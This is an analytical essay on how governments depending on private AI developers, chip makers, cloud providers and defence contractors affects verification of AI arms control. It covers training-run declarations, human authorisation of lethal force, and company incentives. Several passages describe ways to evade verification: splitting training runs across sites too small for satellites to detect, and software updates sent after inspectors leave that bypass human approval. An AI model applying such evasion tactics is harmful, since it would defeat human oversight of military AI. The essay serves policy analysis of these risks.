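# Private companies in the verification of AI arms control

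## Arms control, verification and military-relevant AI

In arms control, states agree to limit the development, possession or use of particular weapons or military capabilities. Rival states accept such limits when a weapon threatens to leave both less safe. The New START treaty, for example, capped the deployed strategic nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia until it expired in February 2026. Governments and researchers now ask whether similar limits could work for artificial intelligence. One difficulty is that private companies build the leading AI models, make the chips and run the data centres, so they hold much of the evidence needed to check whether a state is complying.

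Writers differ on what military AI arms control covers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines it as diplomatic frameworks that limit military uses of AI where these pose substantial risks to public safety, deterrence or the balance of power. The paper's prominent example, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, fits this definition awkwardly. It is a proposed form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that made a bid for sole dominance in AI. States would not agree to any limits under this scheme, so there would be no commitments to verify.

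Military-relevant AI means AI built for armed forces, and also general-purpose AI that could give them a significant capability. Fujimoto and Benz use a narrower definition, counting only systems that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. That excludes a model in a civilian data centre until a military uses it, which may be too late for arms control. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says one purpose of verification is to let a state show that its civilian computing is not doing military work, which no state could do if the rules ignored civilian systems. But Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists military uses ranging from targeting recommendations to routine back-office work, and one model may well serve for both. Nearly every leading model could then count as military-relevant, depending on what "significant"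 means, and states have no agreed test for that.

Monitoring means gathering evidence about whether a party keeps an agreement. Verification also includes judging that evidence. Negotiations over a proposed ban on nuclear tests in early 1963 showed the difference. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that each government was deciding how much remaining doubt it could accept, and that no instrument produced either number. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

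Enforcement is the response to a finding of breach, such as a penalty or the other side's withdrawal. Good verification does not guarantee enforcement, since a state can prove that its rival cheated and then do nothing. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or notification channel, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting the capabilities either side can build.

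### The companies that rules would reach

Treaties bind states, so a company cannot, strictly speaking, break one. A state that signs a treaty passes laws requiring companies on its territory to keep records, admit inspectors or stop certain activities. It usually also sets up a national authority, a government office that deals with the treaty's inspectors and collects companies' declarations, which are formal statements of facilities, quantities or activities that others can check. Treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear materials already cover private plants in this way.

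If a company hides an activity, its government may be in breach of an arms control agreement without knowing it. A government that wants to comply therefore has to police its own industry before it can reassure a rival. The rival will also want to know whether the company or the government was responsible for any hidden activity.

A covered company is one that has duties under a rule, and four kinds matter for AI. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains AI models and offers them to users. A chip maker, such as Nvidia, designs or manufactures the processors used to train and run models. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, operates data centres and rents out their computing power. A defence contractor, such as Lockheed Martin or Anduril, builds weapons and military software for armed forces.

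Some firms fall under more than one heading. Google trains models, designs chips and rents out computing, so it would owe duties under each. Fujimoto and Benz describe defence contractors partnering with AI companies to build military applications on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Software that proposes targets to soldiers may therefore contain a model from a developer that has never sold a weapon.

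Two example rules make it easier to see which of these companies a given agreement would touch, and how.

### Rule A: declaring large training runs

Rule A requires that training runs above a set amount of computation be declared and monitored. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. The rule follows Daley's August 2026 reference case, an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and the agreement would prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size.

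In Daley's version, national law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to generate tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A technical secretariat under joint US-Chinese control would receive a narrow set of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it could request managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. The records provide monitoring, which the comparison and inspection turn into verification, and the agreed consequences provide enforcement.

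Computation is convenient to regulate because it can be counted. The total for a run is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds the run lasts. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in total. Twice as many chips would reach the same total in 50 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how fast they are can therefore calculate the most computation the site could have performed in a given period, and ask what the owner did with it.

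Governments worry about the capability of the finished model, and computation is only a proxy for that. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed computation threshold will tend to catch less over time. Still, no direct measurement of capability is available. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur.

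Rule A is a limited form of arms control. A state could train a model of any size, provided it gave notice and let the monitors watch. Daley calls this a bargain for warning, weaker than a cap on capability. Rule A still counts as arms control because it forbids large secret training runs and binds both parties.

Daley acknowledges that he assumes a shared interest in such a bargain and does not establish one. The assumption is plausible if both sides expect development to continue and neither thinks a small lead would become a monopoly. If a large enough lead brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading country would lose by giving warning and would have little reason to sign. The two-country setting is also a simplification, since a working agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. Daley gives three warnings that easing one difficulty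 of verification can worsen another, a problem that even willing parties would face.

### Rule B: a human decision behind lethal force

Rule B requires a human to authorise every use of lethal force. Fujimoto and Benz cite a similar proposal in a 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, which recommends banning the use of autonomous weapons independently of humans. Most of the argument about Rule B would concern the meaning of "authorise". An officer who approves each target just before a drone fires has plainly authorised the strike. It is less clear whether an officer has authorised each use of force by approving a list of forty targets in the morning, or by switching on a missile defence system that determines when to fire. A treaty would have to settle such cases before anyone could verify compliance with it.

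Rule A concerns development and Rule B concerns use, and neither can replace the other. If a developer declares a huge training run and gives monitors everything they ask to see, but an army then connects the finished model to armed drones that fire on their own, the state has kept Rule A and broken Rule B. Rule A would not apply at all if the army instead used a small image-recognition model trained on a single server, far below any threshold. A state could also break Rule A but keep Rule B by training an enormous model in secret while having a person make every decision to fire.

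Training a large model also leaves more evidence than authorising a strike. A training run takes weeks in a building that uses a lot of power, and it involves developers, cloud providers and chip makers, whose chips can be counted. Authorising a strike takes seconds and may leave only a log entry on a military network. A software setting can determine whether a drone waits for approval, so an inspector could take the drone apart and still be unsure how the army had used it. Defence contractors know how the approval step works because they built it, but the record of whether anyone followed it usually belongs to the armed forces.

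### Where US-Chinese diplomacy stands

Washington and Beijing have adopted neither rule, but they have held talks, which moved quickly in the autumn of 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments held an AI dialogue just before President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September. At a meeting in New York before the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI-related security incidents.

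The visit produced a China-U.S. AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, according to the Chinese list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House announced the same two results but replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), and the governments also planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models.

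Lonergan, writing in early November, argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control because they would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and because they have no mechanism for verification or enforcement. She treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary and non-binding steps that might lower the risk of accidental escalation. The absence of limits seems the more important reason. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system but still counts as arms control because it bans a class of weapons. Adding inspectors to an incident channel would not make it arms control, because it would still ban nothing. Such a channel may still be the right tool for now. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that the time for AI arms control has not yet come, and they note that the Cold War powers also relied on confidence-building.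 Even a hotline depends partly on companies, since a government cannot warn a rival about an accident at a developer unless the developer has reported it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the closest the two governments have come to Rule B, but it still falls short of it. The word "major" seems to leave out a single drone strike, and a human can be involved in an operation without authorising each use of lethal force within it.

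The agreement also rests on Bessent's spoken account. The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). An earlier understanding is narrower but has an official written record. The US record of a 2024 meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden states that both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use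 nuclear weapons.

If Bessent described the Shenzhen conversation accurately, it went beyond confidence-building, because keeping AI from launching major operations by itself is a limit on use. But a spoken account contains no clause that either government could accuse the other of breaking, and nothing that legislators could turn into national law. It also places no duty on defence contractors.

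Nothing comparable has happened on Rule A. In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for US laboratories to keep their technological lead, and Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this is like Daley's front-runner, which loses by giving warning. Public statements may be a poor guide here, since the September dialogue went ahead while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

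## Why governments depend on private companies

During the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators bargained over weapons that their own governments had ordered and owned. Fujimoto and Benz cite three contrasts between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison drew in 2023. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies competing for first place lead the development of AI. Nuclear weapons are physical and need large plants, while AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories. AI also changes so quickly that a treaty may be outdated before negotiators finish it.

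AI does differ from nuclear weapons in who owns the facilities. Companies helped make nuclear weapons (DuPont built the Hanford plutonium works), but the US government owned the plant and the plutonium it produced. The contrast over size is weaker than it used to be. A small laboratory can still find a better training method, but the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts, according to the research group Epoch AI. Governments can easily see a site like that, but they don't own it.

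The argument that verification depends on companies has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Private companies build the most capable AI and own most of the computing that runs it.
2. Those companies hold the evidence of whether a state is complying.
3. Governments cannot get enough of that evidence by other means.
4. Therefore verification needs the companies' cooperation, or laws that compel it.

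Whether governments need private companies' help depends on how much information is enough. Governments can always learn something without that help, and they may disagree about how much they need, as Khrushchev and Washington did over test-ban inspections. Even a government that can force its companies to hand over records depends on them, because somebody at the company has to keep the records and explain them.

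There is good evidence that private companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data omit some owners, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) likewise describes AI as mainly a product of civilian engineers.

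AI developers often train their models on computers that another company owns. Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, and Amazon owns the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic. Oracle would know how many chips were running in Abilene and how much power they drew, but it would be OpenAI that knew the purpose of a training run there. Epoch AI also finds that much of the world's AI computing takes place outside the leading laboratories, so a government that monitored only the best-known developers would miss it.

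### Access, expertise and the power to stop

Governments may depend on companies for access, expertise, or the power to stop an activity, and ending one kind of dependence does not end the others. The need for access is the most obvious, since an inspector checking a declaration about the Abilene data center would need Oracle to open the building and OpenAI to produce the training records.

Physical access to computers may achieve little without expertise. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Chip makers know a lot about how to build such tools. Even for a hypothetical project under government control, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes giving Nvidia a defence contract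 to speed up work on monitoring features for chips, although it would place verification research in a US Department of Energy national laboratory.

Governments also need someone who can end a forbidden activity, and private companies sometimes can. The operator of a large data centre can cut power to all its chips from a single point (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). A supplier of military software or cloud services can withdraw them. Microsoft did this when it ended some services to the Israeli government, a case that prompted Privacy International's *Big Tech’s bind with military and intelligence agencies*. However, withdrawing a service cannot recall a drone that is already flying, and the customer may find another supplier.

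### Six layers of verification

The premise that governments cannot get the evidence elsewhere needs the most scrutiny. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how one state could check another's large-scale AI work, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. The checking state has to confirm that declared work matched its declaration and followed the rules, and rule out undeclared work on known machines and in hidden data centres. The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

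Security features inside the chips would reveal the most. Each chip would run only approved system software and sign a record of the code and data it had processed, a form of attestation. The developer knows what the code and data are, the cloud provider has the chip, and the chip maker usually decides which system software is approved. These features could not work without the chip maker, and either the developer or the cloud provider could obstruct them. Baker and colleagues also doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state. Replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

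A government could not use network taps without industry's help. These are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, which an analyst then compares with the work that the developer declared. The cloud provider controls the cables, and the analyst can read encrypted traffic only if someone shares the key. A tap that captured all traffic would also require changes to proprietary hardware next to the chips, so the chip maker would have to help too.

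A verifier can estimate how much computation a site has performed by using analog sensors to measure physical signs of activity, such as power draw and temperature. It can also re-run random pieces of the declared training on trusted chips to check whether the declaration is true and accounts for the total computation. A government could learn a whole site's power use from the electricity supplier without involving the site's owner. But it needs the cloud provider's permission to put sensors on the server racks, and the developer's code and data to re-run the training. Even with a full set of sensors, the estimate has a margin of error, so a small undeclared job could go undetected.

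Whistleblower programmes rely on employees who know what their company is doing. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. A large violation could therefore have many potential witnesses, although both models are old and the number may fall as AI does more of the engineering. A government could invite tips without the employer's agreement, but it would probably get more with it. Staff could then check in confidence what their employer had declared, and regular meetings with inspectors would let a nervous employee speak without standing out.

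Interviews rely on what employees of developers, cloud providers and chip makers know, but do not require them to volunteer information. Inspectors ask about an agreed list of subjects and look for inconsistencies in the answers. An inspector from another country cannot question these employees unless the company or its government makes them available. A government can compel them to attend over management's objections, but it is harder to stop management from coaching them beforehand.

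National intelligence agencies could intercept messages, break into a company's network or recruit someone who works there. They could then obtain evidence the company holds without the company handing it over. Baker and colleagues accept that this layer of verification may work without the inspected side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But third parties find such evidence hard to check, and a violator can confine the secret to a small, well-vetted group.

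Governments can get some evidence without companies, mostly through spies and informants. That may be enough to catch a state that is cheating, but it is much less useful to a state that is complying and wants to prove it. A rival that finds no sign of a secret training run cannot tell whether there was none or whether its spies missed it. Most of the verification layers that could settle the question need access to machines and records.

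### What armed forces buy

Companies supply armed forces with much of their AI, as well as the chips and cloud services that run it. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, a June 2026 survey produced with the peace organisation PAX, examines military contracts at 17 companies. AMD, Cisco, IBM and Nvidia provide chips and networks. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX provide cloud services, software and generative AI. Anduril and Palantir are newer defence contractors that grew with venture capital, and the remaining five are the world's largest arms producers, including Lockheed Martin and RTX.

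The five companies that own 71% of the world's AI computing are all on that list of military suppliers, counting Google under its parent Alphabet. A government drafting Rule A would therefore negotiate with many of the same firms as a government drafting Rule B.

Privacy International and PAX, which campaign for binding rules on military AI, deliberately chose the biggest companies. Their list shows that armed forces buy a great deal from a few large suppliers, but not what share of military AI is commercial or whether an army could manage without commercial AI. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, likewise finds in procurement data that the Department of Defense increasingly directs its AI investments to a handful of technology firms. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on classified military networks, according to *Warren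 Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

Warren was still urging companies to publish those contracts in July. Journalists at The Intercept (2026) had to file a freedom of information lawsuit to get more than 400 pages about the US military's contracts with Anthropic and its main competitors, and many of the documents were heavily redacted. A foreign inspector could expect even more difficulty learning the terms of sale than outsiders in the same country face.

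### Watching from outside

States have verified treaties without help from industry before. Lamberth and Scharre note that the parties to SALT I, SALT II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on their own intelligence collection. Large data centres also seem easy to spot by satellite. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about as much power as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and a big site gives off distinctive heat and needs transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Chinese sites can be observed too, since the catalogue in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data centre.

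The first difficulty is that satellites may miss smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. That many chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, so if Rule A's threshold were at or below that figure, a state could cross it at a site that satellites might miss. It could also divide the work. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together.

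Coverage is also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Governments could find more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no spies. Epoch AI did trace the ownership of 15.7 million chips to particular companies. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. One per cent of that last group would be 33,600 chips, more than three times the number in the example above.

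Much of the outside evidence also starts with companies. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements and news reports, among other sources, before it turns to satellite images and permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on company publications alone and recommends satellite images as an independent check. The advice is sensible, but a company helping its government hide a data centre would not announce it, so analysts would lose that clue about where to point the satellite.

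Even if a government could detect every data centre, it would not know what each one was doing. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. A training run has no such signature. Power readings may help to separate training from ordinary use of a finished model, but Baker and colleagues judge them too coarse to complete any of the checks that verification requires. They treat satellite images as a supplement because locating a building does not reveal how its owner uses it.

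Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and their components. They also think that physical inspections can often replace technology that is not ready. Both approaches depend on industry, because governments need the manufacturer's records to follow chips from the factory, and inspectors need access to the data centre.

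### When the state takes over

A state could build its own AI laboratory or nationalise an existing one. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will play a major role in future AI projects. AI laboratories are in private hands as of 2026, but a law could change that. If the US government took over OpenAI, it would no longer need the company's permission to read the training records or stop a training run.

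A government that nationalised its own AI companies would still need others. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Of these five companies, the United States can nationalise only Micron. Expertise is also hard to seize, because researchers can resign after a government takes over their laboratory.

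Nationalisation may also make it harder for a rival government to verify compliance. A private company sometimes has reasons to tell inspectors things that its government would prefer to hide, and it loses those reasons when it becomes part of the government. Nationalisation would give the evidence to the government under suspicion without making it any easier for the rival to obtain.

### Models without a supplier

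An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without its developer's involvement. Once an army has a copy on its own servers, even a cooperative developer cannot see what the army does with it or switch it off.

The damage to Rule A is limited, because somebody had to train the model before releasing it. If that training run was above the threshold, the developer and its cloud provider had evidence of it at the time. But an army can then adapt the finished model to military work with far less computation than the original training took, perhaps well below any threshold. Under Rule A, governments would learn that a powerful general-purpose model existed, but not that someone had turned it into a weapon.

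The objection is much more serious for Rule B. Suppose an army downloads a model, has its own engineers connect it to armed drones, and runs everything on military computers. No developer or cloud provider could detect this. The maker of the drones may know nothing about the new software, and the maker of the chips would know only that it had sold them. If the army hires a defence contractor to do the integration, the contractor has useful evidence, but only about the design.

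Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features or network taps could cover even small-scale use of a frontier model, for instance by encrypting its parameters so that only monitored chips could run it. This would work only for models that have stayed under their developers' control, because nobody can retrieve copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. They also concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, which their six layers of verification would not cover.

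### Evidence from the battlefield

Another problem with Rule B, even when a supplier is involved, is that the armed forces usually keep the record of who approved a strike. Privacy International argues that technology companies must monitor how military and intelligence customers use their services or, if auditing is impossible, end the contracts. An analysis from Fudan University expresses similar doubt that company principles can become verifiable limits inside classified operations.

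The number of records would be large. According to the same analysis, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in May 2026 that US forces had used Palantir's Maven Smart System for strike missions involving 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Many officers could have worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long any of them spent on a decision. To check whether a person authorised each strike, an inspector would need the military's logs and would probably also need to interview some of the officers.

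Lamberth and Scharre suggest ways to verify limits on military AI that do not start with companies. States could accept intrusive inspections, or they could regulate features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight, payload or autonomous behaviour. These ideas suit some rules better than Rule B. A drone's size and payload do not show whether it waits for approval, and one that waits during a demonstration may not wait after a software update.

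A contractor could help with that last problem by showing inspectors that the software it delivered contained an approval step, whether it had built a way around that step, and when it had sent updates. This would establish that the army was able to comply, but the contractor will often be no better able than anyone else to tell whether it did.

### How far each rule depends on companies

The argument that governments depend on private companies holds for Rule A as long as the threshold stays high. Companies own most of the computing, and while satellites can find the larger buildings, only people with access to the chips and training records can tell what happened inside. Intelligence agencies may catch some cheats without that access, and nationalisation would change who has to grant it. The argument weakens as the threshold falls because more of the relevant computing would sit in small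 sites that neither satellites nor the big cloud providers could see, not because governments would need companies less.

The argument mostly fails for Rule B, because the armed forces hold most of the evidence of compliance. If a treaty placed every duty on Palantir and none on the army, inspectors would get the design of the approval screen but no record of who had used it. Governments still depend on contractors to explain how weapons work. They also depend on suppliers to withdraw services from an army that breaks the rule, unless the army runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

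## How company incentives depart from security aims

Inspectors checking Rule A would rely on companies for evidence, so they would need to know whether those companies have reason to supply it honestly. A company's incentives align with a rule when complying is its best choice, given the gains and risks of cheating and what its rivals are likely to do.

A company's incentives can differ from its values. A developer could sincerely want governments to know about every large training run and still hide one of its own, because it expects a less scrupulous rival to hide one and pull ahead. A legal obligation may not be enough to prevent this kind of concealment. The law may require a cloud provider to report a customer's training run, but if nobody checks and the customer pays well, the provider makes more money by not reporting it. Conversely, a chip maker whose managers think arms control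 is foolish may comply fully if it would lose its export licences for cheating.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a company would gain G by cheating, inspectors would catch it with probability p, and it would lose L if they did. On average, cheating does not pay when

p × L > G

For example, with invented figures, a developer might earn an extra $500 million by skipping Rule A's declaration and reaching the market early. If the chance of detection is 20%, only a loss of more than $2.5 billion would deter the developer, because 20% of $2.5 billion is $500 million. A $100 million fine would have an expected cost of only $20 million, which the company could treat as a business expense. Losing access to a market worth $10 billion would have an expected cost of $2 billion, four times the gain.

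A huge potential loss won't deter cheating if detection is unlikely enough. With $10 billion at stake, the developer breaks even at a 5% chance of detection, so at 4% it would gain by cheating. A developer that can spread a training run over several sites too small for satellites to notice may well face odds that low.

The condition is only a rough guide. It treats a certain $500 million as equal to a one-in-five chance of $2.5 billion, though a cautious board would pay to avoid the gamble. It also ignores that a company cannot lose more than it has. At 20% detection, a start-up worth $1 billion would have an expected loss of at most $200 million, however large the fine. Only a detection rate above 50% would deter it from taking the $500 million. L includes fines set by statute, and can also include lost customers, lost contracts and prison for executives.

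### What outsiders cannot see

Hidden information is a relevant fact that one side knows and the other cannot observe. A rule can give a company a reason to keep such a fact to itself. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, called for very costly safeguards or even a pause in development if a model crossed certain capability thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic itself argued this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

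The test results also left room for judgement. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but it could not tell whether they had passed it. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards in those cases. A less careful developer could settle every doubt in its own favour, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it had lied. Rule A is less vulnerable to this because computation can be counted, but the developer would still know best whether two training runs, each at 60% of the threshold, were really one run split in two.

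Outsiders know least about the models that companies never sell. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, point out that a developer may keep its best model for its own research or for trading on financial markets. No customer would examine such a model, and the developer might see little reason to spend money on safeguards for it.

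Hidden action is conduct that the other side cannot observe. CNAS cites reports that safety guardrails take up 5% to 16% of the computing that leading developers use to run their models. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models could therefore save $50 million to $160 million a year by removing the guardrails. It might satisfy an inspector in March and cut them back in April, and most customers would not notice. Similarly, under Rule B, a defence contractor could wait until the inspectors had left and then send out a software update that automatically approves a strike if the officer has not responded within ten seconds.

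### Trade secrets

Even a company that complies with a rule has reasons to withhold evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside experts to review the company's risk reports in some circumstances, with few or no redactions. The reviewers can publish their criticisms but not proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

Those details are close to what Rule A would require a developer to declare. The computation used in a training run depends mainly on model size and the amount of data, so a rival that learned the total computation and one of these could estimate the other. The developer would therefore have a legitimate commercial reason to keep its declaration from competitors.

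Anthropic's arrangement suggests that secrecy need not prevent verification, since the reviewers see nearly everything and the restriction applies to what they publish. But Anthropic selects those reviewers, and it would probably be much less willing to show the same pages to an inspector from a joint US-Chinese secretariat, who might pass them to a Chinese developer. A company could also use secrecy as an excuse to hide an illegal training run. It would object to inspection on the same grounds as a company protecting a valuable method, and an inspector could not easily tell the two apart from outside.

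### Selling to the army that must comply

Military revenue can pull a company towards a security aim or away from it, depending on the aim. CNAS expects governments to be even more cautious buyers than businesses, with no tolerance for military systems that act unpredictably, so a contractor that wants to sell to them has good reason to make its products reliable. It may have no such reason to follow Rule B, because a drone that reliably hits the right target without waiting for approval might suit an army very well.

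CNAS warns that governments may push AI companies to relax their guardrails for military and police work, and says Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon is about this. A company that refuses may lose the sale to one that agrees.

The condition for deterrence fails when an army asks a contractor to leave out the approval step. The government that would have to punish the contractor is also the customer that asked for the breach, so the penalty, L, may be close to zero. Better detection by that government would not help, because the army knows about the breach from the start. The penalty would have to come from elsewhere, such as a foreign government, a court or the contractor's other customers.

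### Influence over the rule-maker

Companies can also try to change the rule. Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the companies best able to design workable AI rules also have the strongest incentive to avoid any rule that constrains them more than their rivals. Legislators need these companies' knowledge but cannot easily separate it from the companies' interests.

Anthropic's proposals for legislation are an example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the company's chief executive (Amodei 2026), calls for a law that covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and measures to control the pace of development. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so that requirement would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has none.

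The proposal on speed looks less self-serving. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei suggested developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days. A company writing rules for its own convenience would be unlikely to propose one several times stricter than its current practice. The gap makes more sense if Anthropic would accept a long wait as long as its competitors had to wait too.

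A company can also become too important to punish. CNAS warns that a government would struggle to regulate a monopoly supplier of powerful AI, because society would depend on the company and the company could resist constraints. Several large suppliers compete today, but the same difficulty could arise on a smaller scale. If a government runs its classified networks on one company's models, that company may reasonably doubt a threat to exclude it from a $10 billion market.

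### The race as a game

The effect of rivals is easiest to see in a game with two developers. Each decides whether to comply with Rule A or cheat, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are illustrative and have no unit. The first number in each cell is developer 1's payoff, and the second is developer 2's.

| | Developer 2 complies | Developer 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
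| **Developer 1 cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer 2 complies, developer 1 gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If developer 2 cheats, developer 1 gets 2 by cheating and 1 by complying. Cheating is better in both cases, and developer 2 can reason the same way. Both therefore cheat and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

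Now suppose cheating carries an expected penalty of 1.5, such as a 20% chance of losing 7.5. Cheating now yields 2.5 if the other developer complies, less than the 3 from complying, and 0.5 if the other cheats, less than the 1 from complying. Each developer therefore does better by complying, whatever the other does. Any expected penalty above 1 would be enough, because without a penalty cheating gains exactly 1 in either case.

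The penalty has to apply to both developers. If it applies only to developer 1, developer 2 will cheat and get 4, while developer 1 complies and gets 1. Developer 1 would then have good reason to lobby against the rule, even if it would have welcomed one that bound everybody. American companies are in this position when a national law does not cover their Chinese competitors, which is an argument for making Rule A international. An international rule would still fail if a government ordered its own company to cheat.

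Real companies face this choice repeatedly, so a developer could comply for as long as its rival does and stop when it finds the rival cheating. The cheater would then gain 1 once and lose 1 in every later round, so cheating would not be worthwhile unless it cares little about the future or expects its early lead to be decisive. But this strategy only works if developers can see what their rivals are doing. Companies that try to arrange this among themselves may also face problems under competition law. CNAS notes that coordination on safety can look like collusion to the authorities, and recommends explicit legal protection for some of it.

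### Anthropic gives up its pause commitment

When Anthropic first published its scaling policy in September 2023, it committed to pausing the development and deployment of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

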